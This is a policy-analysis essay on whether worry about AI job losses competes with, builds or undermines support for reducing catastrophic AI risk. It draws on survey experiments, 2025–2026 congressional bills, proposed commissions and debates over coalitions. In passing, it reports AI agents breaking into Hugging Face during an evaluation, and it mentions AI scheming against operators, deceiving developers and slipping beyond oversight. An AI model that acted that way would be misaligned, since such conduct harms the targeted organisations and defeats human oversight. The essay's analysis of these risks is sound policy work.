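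Other pandemic studies had conflicting results. One found a small drop in climate concern in Norway, and another found an increase in several European countries. Sisco and colleagues, whose work Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe, offer a way to reconcile some of these results by distinguishing a finite pool of attention from a finite pool of worry. In their data from several countries, attention to climate change fell during the pandemic, but worry about it often didn't.

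Given this distinction, steady public worry about catastrophic risk may not stop other issues from drawing policy attention away from it. Policy attention consists of hearings, bills and press coverage, which are more like the tweets than the survey answers. Competing issues may also reduce support for policies. In a survey experiment by Genschel and colleagues, Europeans gave less support to climate policies when the message also mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression.

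However, a virus has little to do with the climate, while a layoff caused by AI comes from the same technology that might cause a catastrophe. A flood may be a better comparison. Błaszczyk and Dyczek report that people who have experienced floods or heatwaves tend to take climate change more seriously, although the average effect is small.

### Testing the idea on AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether concern about one AI risk crowds out concern about another. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.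 The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing catastrophes and present harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines. The last column is the probability of getting a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. By convention, a result is significant if this probability is below 0.05.

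| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
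| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point out of five. They did not make people care less about present harms. Six of the seven estimates of the headlines' effect on concern about present harms are positive, but only one of those is significant. The negative estimate, from the second experiment, was close to significant, but the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it.

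Participants were also more concerned about present harms than about a catastrophe to begin with. They thought AI was both more capable of causing present harms and more likely to cause them. Job losses were among the harms they found most pressing, along with bias and misinformation.

These results are good evidence that talk of catastrophe doesn't crowd out concern about jobs. They are much weaker evidence on the question here, whether concern about jobs crowds out concern about catastrophe. The finite pool of worry hypothesis predicts that near threats push out distant ones. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether a distant threat pushes out near ones, which the hypothesis gives less reason to expect. They also showed one group headlines about present harms, but the regressions in their article estimate only the effects of the catastrophe headlines. Their data are public, so other researchers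 can check whether the present-harm headlines lowered concern about catastrophe.

I would expect any such effect to be small in an experiment like this.

Participants in the experiments spent a few minutes reading five headlines, whereas a season of layoffs lasts for months. They could also report more worry about every risk on a rating scale, but a committee chairman with one free afternoon has to choose which risk to work on. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the experiments concern individuals and don't show how institutions set agendas, fund work and direct regulators.

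### The opposite complaint

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The British House of Lords made a milder version of the complaint: it thought catastrophe unlikely but possible, and did not want apocalyptic fears to distract policymakers from cyberattacks and disinformation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that people in rich countries choose which future dangers to worry about, while people in poorer ones are already suffering from misinformation.

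*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Its proponents claim that such talk does this by attracting hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate the policy debate, letting companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet.

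The paper found little support for most of this. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the paper attributes both this and the increased fear of extinction to the release of ChatGPT. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. The paper also cites a 2023 review by Grunewald, which found that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown while talk of extinction increased. Not all the authors were neutral, since one works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development.

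One weakness in Grunewald's evidence is that attention to AI as a whole was growing quickly, so both subjects could gain attention even if each took some from the other. The California bills are more informative, because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk and signed bills on present harms such as deepfakes. But he said he vetoed it because it could burden the state's AI companies and ignored the risks of smaller models, not because deepfakes deserved more attention.

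Catastrophic risk did not dominate Congress in those years either. In December 2024 a House task force published a 273-page report on AI policy that used the word "catastrophic" once, in a footnote, according to the Center for AI Policy's *How Congress Dropped the Ball on AI Safety*. The Center campaigned for laws to reduce such risks, and the task force could have discussed them in other words. Still, if talk of extinction had distracted Congress from present harms, the task force would probably have written a different report.

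### What voters and Congress attended to in 2026

AI was a much bigger political issue by 2026. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote in the November midterms, which gave Democrats both houses of Congress. That figure combines people who feared for their jobs with people who were angry about electricity bills or afraid of losing control of AI. People also tend to overstate how much any one issue affected their vote. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

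The campaign fits the competition argument well. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), lists job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots as the subjects that candidates of both parties raised. All three affect people's daily lives. Mollenkamp, in *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*, had reported in June that anxiety about jobs, communities and the environment was driving many proposals to regulate AI.

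After the election, though, leading Democrats in the Senate turned to safety. On 19 November John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates for majority leader. His letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026) begins with young people who can't get onto "the first rung" of a career, then covers energy bills, water shortages and experts' warnings of a catastrophic incident. Most of his proposals were about catastrophic risk. He wanted independent evaluation of AI systems, protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, and perhaps a ban on AI systems that improve themselves, but he proposed no programme for displaced workers.

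Van Hollen replied four days later. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) lists his main concerns as mandatory independent evaluations, legal liability for developers, the costs of data centres, export controls and more openness about the industry's finances. Only the data centre costs have much to do with household budgets, and none of the items is a jobs programme.

Letters in a leadership contest take very little effort to write. Committee records are a better guide to what Congress focused on, although a few examples can't show how it divided its time.

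| Date | What Congress did | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI and biosecurity | Catastrophic risk, and AI's benefits for medicine |
| April 2026 | A bill to renew the main training law was introduced in the House | Jobs |
| June 2026 | The House Science Committee approved a bill to put the federal AI standards office into law | Evaluation and security |
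| September 2026 | Senator Josh Hawley planned an investigation of OpenAI over a cyberattack | Control of AI systems |
| December 2026 | A House Science subcommittee held a hearing on how AI improves lives | Benefits |

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) describes the first of these, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes the standards bill. Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026) reported that dozens of other AI bills were waiting in both chambers by mid-September. Some House Democrats wanted to delay that month's recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

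Dangerous events seem to have done the most to put AI safety on the agenda. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, Hawley, a Missouri Republican, planned an investigation, which IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona called for a select committee after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and warned that the rush to build self-improving AI could destroy humanity, according to *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, published by Gallego's office. The Cuban missile crisis similarly pushed arms control up the agenda in 1962, at the height of the automation scare.

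Concern about jobs has led to little action in Congress, despite its supposed advantage over concern about catastrophic risk. The bill to renew the training law has stalled, and House appropriators want deep cuts in training grants. If concern about jobs were using up Congress's capacity to act on AI, we would expect Congress to have done more about jobs.

Investigations planned for 2027 also suggest that concern about jobs and concern about catastrophic risk are each more likely to lose attention to other AI subjects than to each other. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) sorts what lawmakers have promised under ten headings, including Nvidia and chips, data centres, and Elon Musk's companies. Neither jobs nor catastrophic risk has a heading. This may be partly because investigators look for wrongdoing, and a company can lawfully replace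 its staff with software.

Concern about jobs could also do harm without taking attention from catastrophic risk. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* warns that a backlash against disruption might produce badly reasoned laws, such as broad bans on new data centres. Congress might then believe it had dealt with AI despite doing little about the most dangerous systems. This fear is reasonable, though a ban on data centres would also slow AI companies down.

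### Three proposed bodies

Competition would be easiest to see if two new bodies needed the same people and money. Three proposals from 2026 allow a comparison.

| | Workforce commission | AI risk commission | Joint select committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | How AI may change work, and what governments and employers should do | The government's role, developers' duties, information sharing and foreign alliances | The danger of automated AI research and development |
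| Sponsor | American Enterprise Institute and Urban Institute | Zoë Baird, a former technology adviser at the Commerce Department | Center for American Progress |
| Members | People from business, labour, universities and government | Leaders of congressional committees, former officials, companies, public interest groups and experts | Members of both houses |
| Money | Private donors | Congress, presumably | Congress |
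| Timetable | One year | First report within six months | Not yet set |
| Status in December 2026 | At work | Proposed | Proposed |

The first is the Urban Institute's Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce. Its chairs are Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a Republican and former Speaker of the House. They hope to influence the platforms of the next presidential candidates. Unlike the commission Congress created in 1964, theirs has no legal authority, and nobody in government has to respond to it.

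Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants Congress to have recommendations by spring 2027. She models the commission on those that followed the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. None of the four questions she wants answered is about jobs. The third proposal, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* by the Center for American Progress, is narrower still. It focuses on AI systems that take over the work of building better AI systems, a danger the Center considers urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

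The workforce commission needs no committee time or federal money, so it doesn't compete with the other two for Congress's resources. It may compete with them for donors, since some foundations give to both causes, and for well-known people who can work with both parties. Even there the overlap is modest. Baird used to advise Raimondo, but the two women have taken up different halves of the problem.

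Baird's commission and the joint select committee compete more directly, because both are about catastrophic risk and both would need congressional leaders' time in the first half of 2027. Baird is also a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, so both proposals come from people at the same think tank.

Senators have suggested other versions of an AI committee. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a Senate select committee in September (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). Hickenlooper wants one with "power and resources", and Van Hollen prefers a joint committee. Senate Democrats were still debating the best approach on 20 November, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

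The choice of committee structure affects whether jobs and catastrophic risk compete for attention, because Congress currently handles the two subjects in different places. The House Education and Workforce Committee deals with training, while the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee have taken up AI standards and biosecurity. Each has its own staff and calendar, so Congress can study layoffs and engineered viruses in the same week, which is the parallel work that Baumgartner and Jones describe. A single committee for everything about AI would put both subjects on one calendar, and members facing re-election might well prefer hearings about jobs. A committee with a narrow remit, like the one the Center for American Progress wants, would avoid that problem.

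Bills from every committee share the limited time on the Senate floor. The next majority leader will have to choose among AI bills, spending bills and everything else the party has promised, so a jobs bill and a safety bill could compete directly. In 1961 the Senate found time for both the retraining bill and the bill to create the arms control agency.

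## Whether concern about AI and jobs builds support for reducing catastrophic risk

Worry about losing jobs to AI may neither reduce nor increase worry about catastrophe. People who expect it to build support for reducing catastrophic risk have different reasons. Some think job losses will make voters care enough about AI that politicians have to regulate it. Others hope to bring workers, populists and safety advocates into one coalition. A few argue that losing most jobs to AI would itself be a way of losing control to it, so people who fear for their work are already worried about part of the catastrophe.

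### Which warnings move people to act

Lobbyists and officials mostly decide what happens on issues that voters don't care much about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for warnings about AI that would make the public care. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants more people to press for action on AI risk. In June 2025 the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem, but 57 percent were concerned about its effect on jobs. A warning about jobs connects AI to unemployment, which people already take seriously.

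The researchers then tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, which produced almost 16,000 sets of choices in total. Each question showed four randomly selected messages and asked which was most and which was least likely to make the respondent act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Respondents saw each message about three times on average. A theme scored well if people often chose its messages as the most compelling and rarely as the least. A score of zero meant that people chose its messages as most and least compelling about equally often.

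Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method shows priorities better than the rating scales Hoes and Gilardi used, because respondents can't call everything important. But forced choices only rank the messages against each other. They don't show how many people would sign a petition about jobs, or whether a warning about extinction would move some people if they heard it alone.

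Each theme was also represented by only three messages, a small sample of what could be said about it. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero. Wording may also have lowered the existential messages' scores, but they did poorly in so many groups that better wording probably wouldn't have put them first.

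Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An engineered virus is as much a catastrophic AI risk as a rogue system is, so campaigners against catastrophe don't have to rely on their weakest message. The ranking may also have changed since 2025. The researchers think extinction fails to move people partly because nothing in their experience resembles it, but AI agents have since broken into another company's computers, which is at least a small example of losing control.

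The focus groups are less encouraging for anyone who hopes to build a movement around job losses. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to them as a political issue, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

The test also didn't measure what respondents wanted the government to do. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that anger about everyday harms won't automatically lead to rules against catastrophic ones, but they give an example of how it could. Parents' outrage over suicides linked to chatbots might lead legislators to require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against larger dangers. But legislators might instead only set an age limit for chatbots.

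The example works because a chatbot that harms a child is defective, and a test might have found the defect. A system that replaces an accountant is doing what its maker intended and could pass every safety test. Jobs ranked first, but concern about children seems more likely to lead to testing that would also help against a catastrophe.

### Legislators who work on both

Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican, has sponsored bills on both AI's effect on jobs and its catastrophic risks. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would require developers who use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a system to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over the system's code, training data and internal parameters on request. Anyone who released such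 a system without taking part would pay a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

The testers would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". The bill's definition includes loss of control, scheming against human operators and use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, but also a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets", so the same test would cover jobs and loss of control. Developers would have to take the test, but the department could not block a system that did badly. It would send Congress recommendations each year, and Congress would have to pass another law to act on them.

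Five weeks later, Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or begun retraining because of AI. They would also report the vacancies they had decided not to fill, so the figures would include some of the hidden losses that Buckingham described in 1955. Warner said that "good policy starts with good data" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). The bill contains no penalty for failing to report and no limit on any AI system.

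Warner has since worked on safety as well. His Secure AI Development Act would create a framework for testing the most advanced models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists his Workforce Transparency Act under workforce development.

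Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, went further than any of them by addressing both job loss and catastrophic risk in one bill. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop data centre construction until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Its findings, summarized in *Section by Section* (2026), quote Elon Musk on robots replacing all jobs and on AI as "summoning the demon". The conditions for lifting the ban include government approval of AI products and action on job displacement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) describes a global race to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or to build "an AI that destroys the planet".

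| Bill | Sponsors | Subject | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Mostly catastrophic risk | Require testing of the largest systems | Sponsors asked for a vote in September 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, November 2025 | Hawley, Warner | Jobs | Require quarterly reports on AI layoffs | Referred to committee; House version in June 2026 |
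| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, March 2026 | Sanders | Both | Halt new data centres until Congress acts | Referred to committee; House version in June 2026 |
| Secure AI Development Act, July 2026 | Warner | Safety and security | Set up testing before release | Introduced |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Sanders, Greg Casar | Catastrophic risk | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Unveiled |

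None of these bills has become law, and all of them expire when this Congress ends in early January. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the committee that has the testing bill, became a cosponsor in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). Hawley and Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders for a vote in September, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). But Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the election, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. The data centre bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to the Associated Press report *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), published by PBS.

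Congress has also passed little legislation on AI in general. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, listed one enacted law at the start of August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

### Whether one concern led to the other

The overlap between sponsors is good evidence that the same politicians can work on both problems, as Kennedy and Humphrey did with automation and disarmament, but weaker evidence that worry about jobs made them care about catastrophe. Hawley introduced his testing bill before his jobs bill. When he and Blumenthal asked for a vote on the testing bill, they cited swarms of AI agents hacking into websites. At the end of September, Hawley held a hearing and promised another bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators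 debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

Warner introduced his testing bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI said it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. He had probably started drafting it earlier, but the timing suggests security incidents mattered more than layoffs.

Sanders is a better example of reinforcement. He has focused on the grievances of working people throughout his career, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by March 2026 he was warning of mass job displacement and posting a video of experts discussing human extinction. That was months before the attack on Hugging Face. In February, however, he had met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who have warned about extinction for years, so concern about jobs may not have been what persuaded him. Distrust of the companies seems to link the two subjects for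 him. In its statements about both bills, his office complains that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" are deciding everyone's future.

Later versions of his proposals separated the concerns again. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the data centre bill with nine cosponsors in June. The Senate announcement had warned of harm to "the future of humanity". Her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability". She still spoke of AI's "existential harm" to society, so the changed phrase is only limited evidence of a shift.

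Sanders then turned from jobs to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence across the board. His next bill would permanently ban it, with up to 20 years in prison for anyone who broke the ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose this. The announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, discusses hacking and engineered viruses but doesn't mention employment. Although his supporters worry about work, Sanders saw no need to use their jobs as an argument for one of the strictest laws proposed against catastrophic risk.

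Senator Hickenlooper's letter after the midterms is perhaps a clearer case of concern about jobs reinforcing support for reducing catastrophic risk, since it moved from young people's careers to proposals mostly about safety.

### Job loss as a path to losing control

At a Senate hearing in 2023, Blumenthal read out a warning by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that superhuman intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Then he told Altman, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs." People on Twitter mocked Blumenthal for this. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, jesswhittles agrees that Altman meant extinction, but argues that the two dangers may be closer than they sound.

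The post draws on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues about how people could lose control without any AI system seizing it. Earlier machines moved workers from one kind of job to another, but if AI became better than people at most mental work, it would reduce the need for human labour altogether. People would then earn less, and AI systems would handle a growing share of the economy's resources and decisions. Eventually, the economy might adapt so fully to AI that it stopped maintaining things people need to survive.

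Strikes illustrate the political side of the argument. West Coast longshoremen won their automation agreement in 1960 because they could close the ports. If machines could already have done all their work, a strike would have cost the employers nothing. Governments also depend on workers for revenue and staff, and a government that could get both from AI would have less reason to listen to the public.

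jesswhittles calls the assumptions debatable. AI would have to become better at most mental tasks, employers would have to automate a large majority of valuable work, and people would have to fail to keep overall control of the systems. One reader of the post objected that nobody can list all the mental work people might do, since programming didn't exist 500 years ago, and expected people with AI to find new things to do.

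The political influence of retired people is another reason for doubt. Most do no paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. Votes can evidently protect people who have no economic leverage. But pensioners live among workers who pay for the system and expect to retire one day, so their example is less reassuring for a country where hardly anyone works.

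If the argument is right, mass job loss belongs under catastrophic AI risk, because it could lead to a permanent loss of human control. But people who worry about jobs don't necessarily worry about losing control. Unemployment of 10 percent would cause hardship, but the 90 percent still working could strike. The remedies differ too. A basic income would give people money but no new power over AI systems or the companies that run them. The post suggests instead that humans should perhaps keep some jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure, and that governments could track AI's share of national income, but the job reporting bill would do neither.

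### Measures for jobs and measures for safety

The main objection to the idea that concern about jobs builds support for reducing catastrophic risk is that such concern leads to employment policy instead. When Congress was worried about automation in 1962, it paid to retrain workers and did not restrict automation. Few people in power considered this a failure, because the aim was to help workers adapt.

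Similar remedies for AI could fully succeed without changing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose Congress passes the job reporting bill, funds good training and extends unemployment benefits to a year. A bank then replaces 2,000 clerks with an AI system and reports the layoffs on time, and the clerks find other work. The same system may still be able to help someone design a virus, and the government would know no more about that than before.

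Good policy on jobs might weaken the pressure for AI safety rules, because voters who feel protected have less reason to keep complaining. If Congress paid everyone a dividend from AI companies' profits, voters would also have a reason to want those profits to grow. Workers in defence plants had a similar reason to oppose disarmament in the 1960s.

Some measures could help with both problems, though usually with one more than the other.

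| Measure | Effect on workers | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining and income support | Helps people who lose their jobs | None on the systems themselves |
| Reports on AI layoffs | Shows where jobs are disappearing | Almost none |
| Slower deployment | Gives people more time to adjust | Fewer accidents in use, but not inside laboratories |
| A pause on new data centres | Slows the spread of AI, but costs building work | Slows the growth of computing power, while existing centres keep running |
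| Disclosure by AI developers | Early warning of what AI can replace | Early warning of dangerous abilities and incidents |
| Licensing | Helps if the regulator can consider jobs | Strong, if the regulator can refuse |
| Independent testing | Little | Finds dangers, but stops them only if someone can act on the results |
| Liability for harm | Little, because companies may lawfully replace staff | Makes carelessness expensive |

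Workers would most naturally ask for slower deployment. This would do less to prevent a catastrophe than it first appears, because the most advanced systems can do damage before their developers release them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, so a rule that kept AI out of offices for five years wouldn't have stopped them.

What disclosure reveals depends on who has to report. A bank knows how many clerks it has replaced, but only the developer of the system it bought can find out whether that system would deceive its developers. A single report from developers on what their systems can do without supervision could cover both jobs and safety, since employers and safety officials both have reason to care whether a system can run a project alone for a week. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest to this, because the annual recommendations would have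 to cover threats to both labour markets and human oversight.

Licensing could do the most to address both job loss and catastrophic risk, but only if the regulator has strong powers. The bill by Sanders and Casar would require companies to submit plans before developing advanced systems and to get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Senate negotiators also want the government to be able to block unsafe models, though their draft would override state AI laws in return (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither report describes a power to refuse a system because it would replace too many workers. Such a power would be hard to use because the regulator would have to reject a system for doing its work well.

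Testing could even hurt some workers. Employers hesitate to hand important work to a system that makes things up or deletes files. If tests push developers to fix those faults, employers will trust the systems with more work. That's no reason to avoid testing, but a union that joined a campaign for it should know that testing could put some of its members' jobs at risk.

Liability has a similar limit. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The bill might help the family of someone misled by a chatbot, but a clerk who lost her job to software usually has no legal wrong to sue over.

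### The dispute over a broad coalition

Safety advocates disagree about whether to join forces with people who have other complaints about AI. For years most of them preferred to persuade officials and company staff in private. This approach helped produce President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the British AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI law. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that some of these gains were fragile. Trump cancelled Biden's order, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its law.

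Protests about extinction have stayed small. One outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with other groups. He thinks concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres share one cause, the unaccountable power of a few investors and executives. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns about extinction, thinks the movement has to take "side roads" to reach its goal.

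Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes the idea. He expects a movement about everything to drop the issue of extinction when laws are written, because the demands that draw a crowd, such as a halt to data centres, are often poor policy. He also thinks that safety advocates' best assets are their experts' credibility and vague public support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, said the two sides can't agree on the facts about some subjects, such as data centres' water use.

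Supporters often cite the climate movement, which tied local problems such as traffic pollution to a global one. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, believes having many factions worked for that movement because they all wanted to slow global warming. She wonders whether the groups concerned about AI could ever agree on a comparable goal. Screenwriters, for example, want their contracts to limit the use of AI, while a town may want a data centre built elsewhere.

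PauseAI US, a campaign group, welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they agree with the group's proposed solutions. A laid-off programmer and someone who fears extinction can both support a pause in AI development without agreeing on why. The demand stays the same whoever joins, so the group can't easily lose sight of catastrophic risk. But it will recruit fewer workers than a campaign for severance pay, and a pause would do nothing for people who have already lost their jobs.

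People who share a demand can also disagree about how far to go. When Sanders and Casar proposed their ban, the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised them but called for "a more measured approach".

Leicht's warning seems most convincing for coalitions built only on complaints, since legislators can answer a complaint about jobs with a jobs bill. It is less convincing for coalitions that first agree on testing or licensing. His alternative also has a problem, because expert credibility did not stop the next president from revoking Biden's order.

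### Drawing on labour unrest

Some people expect job losses to draw crowds of protesters, which warnings about extinction have not done. McCoy thinks the protests that matter will be about everyday issues, including jobs. Transformer argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have more influence over AI companies than researchers do. One reader of an earlier Transformer article predicted something like "an industrial-era labor revolt".

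Organizers and workers might want different things, which creates an ethical problem. Sherman is open about extinction being his main concern. An organizer who hid that concern from laid-off workers would be asking them to risk arrest or a future employer's displeasure for a purpose they hadn't chosen. Someone who thought unrest was the best way to prevent extinction would also have a reason to welcome layoffs, or to oppose help that might calm people. The honest course is to tell workers about both aims and to support help for them even if it makes the protests smaller.

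Unrest can also turn violent. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about the risk of extinction, and many strangers online celebrated the attack, apparently out of anger at rich executives. The man had reportedly posted on the public forum of PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Sherman had earlier lost a job at the Center for AI Safety after clips circulated of him talking about burning down laboratories. He said he regretted the remarks. Transformer argues that organized politics gives angry people a peaceful outlet, and that decades of climate campaigning did not produce the violence one might have feared.

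Job losses may also lead to little lasting protest. Seismic's focus groups suggest that many people who lost a job would look for a training course rather than protest. Workers can't strike once AI has replaced them, and the workers who are hardest to replace have the least reason to strike. Unemployment may also fall, as it did after 1964, and protests may shrink as a result.

Even if unrest over jobs wins concessions, they may not reduce catastrophic risk. West Coast employers paid longshoremen to accept mechanization and then brought in the machines. Companies that use AI could make similar deals with their workers without anyone having tested the systems.

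## Whether missed job forecasts discredit warnings of catastrophe

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has forecast mass unemployment and has also warned that AI could slip out of human control. If the unemployment doesn't come, people may stop believing his warning about control too. They may also stop believing researchers who never mentioned jobs, because outsiders have trouble telling alarmed experts apart. Commentators who want to calm the public can already cite the automation scare as a precedent.

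### How commentators use the 1960s

Pethokoukis (2026), in *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out*, a November post for the American Enterprise Institute, wrote that low unemployment and spiking fears about automation were occurring together again, and that history might have a lesson for "the automation worriers". The comparison fits the 1960s poorly, because Americans then worried most while unemployment was above 5 percent and lost interest when it fell below 4. His description fits 1955 or the late 2010s better. The difference matters because good employment figures ended the argument in 1966, but today people are worried despite them.

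Pethokoukis doubts that AI will wipe out office work, but he has not dismissed other dangers for that reason. In February, in *The end of work?* (Pethokoukis, 2026), he wrote that AI could become the central issue of the 2028 election if it took over most office tasks within 18 months, or if there was a growing sense that self-improving systems were "slipping beyond human oversight". Even if he is right about jobs, the problem of control could remain.

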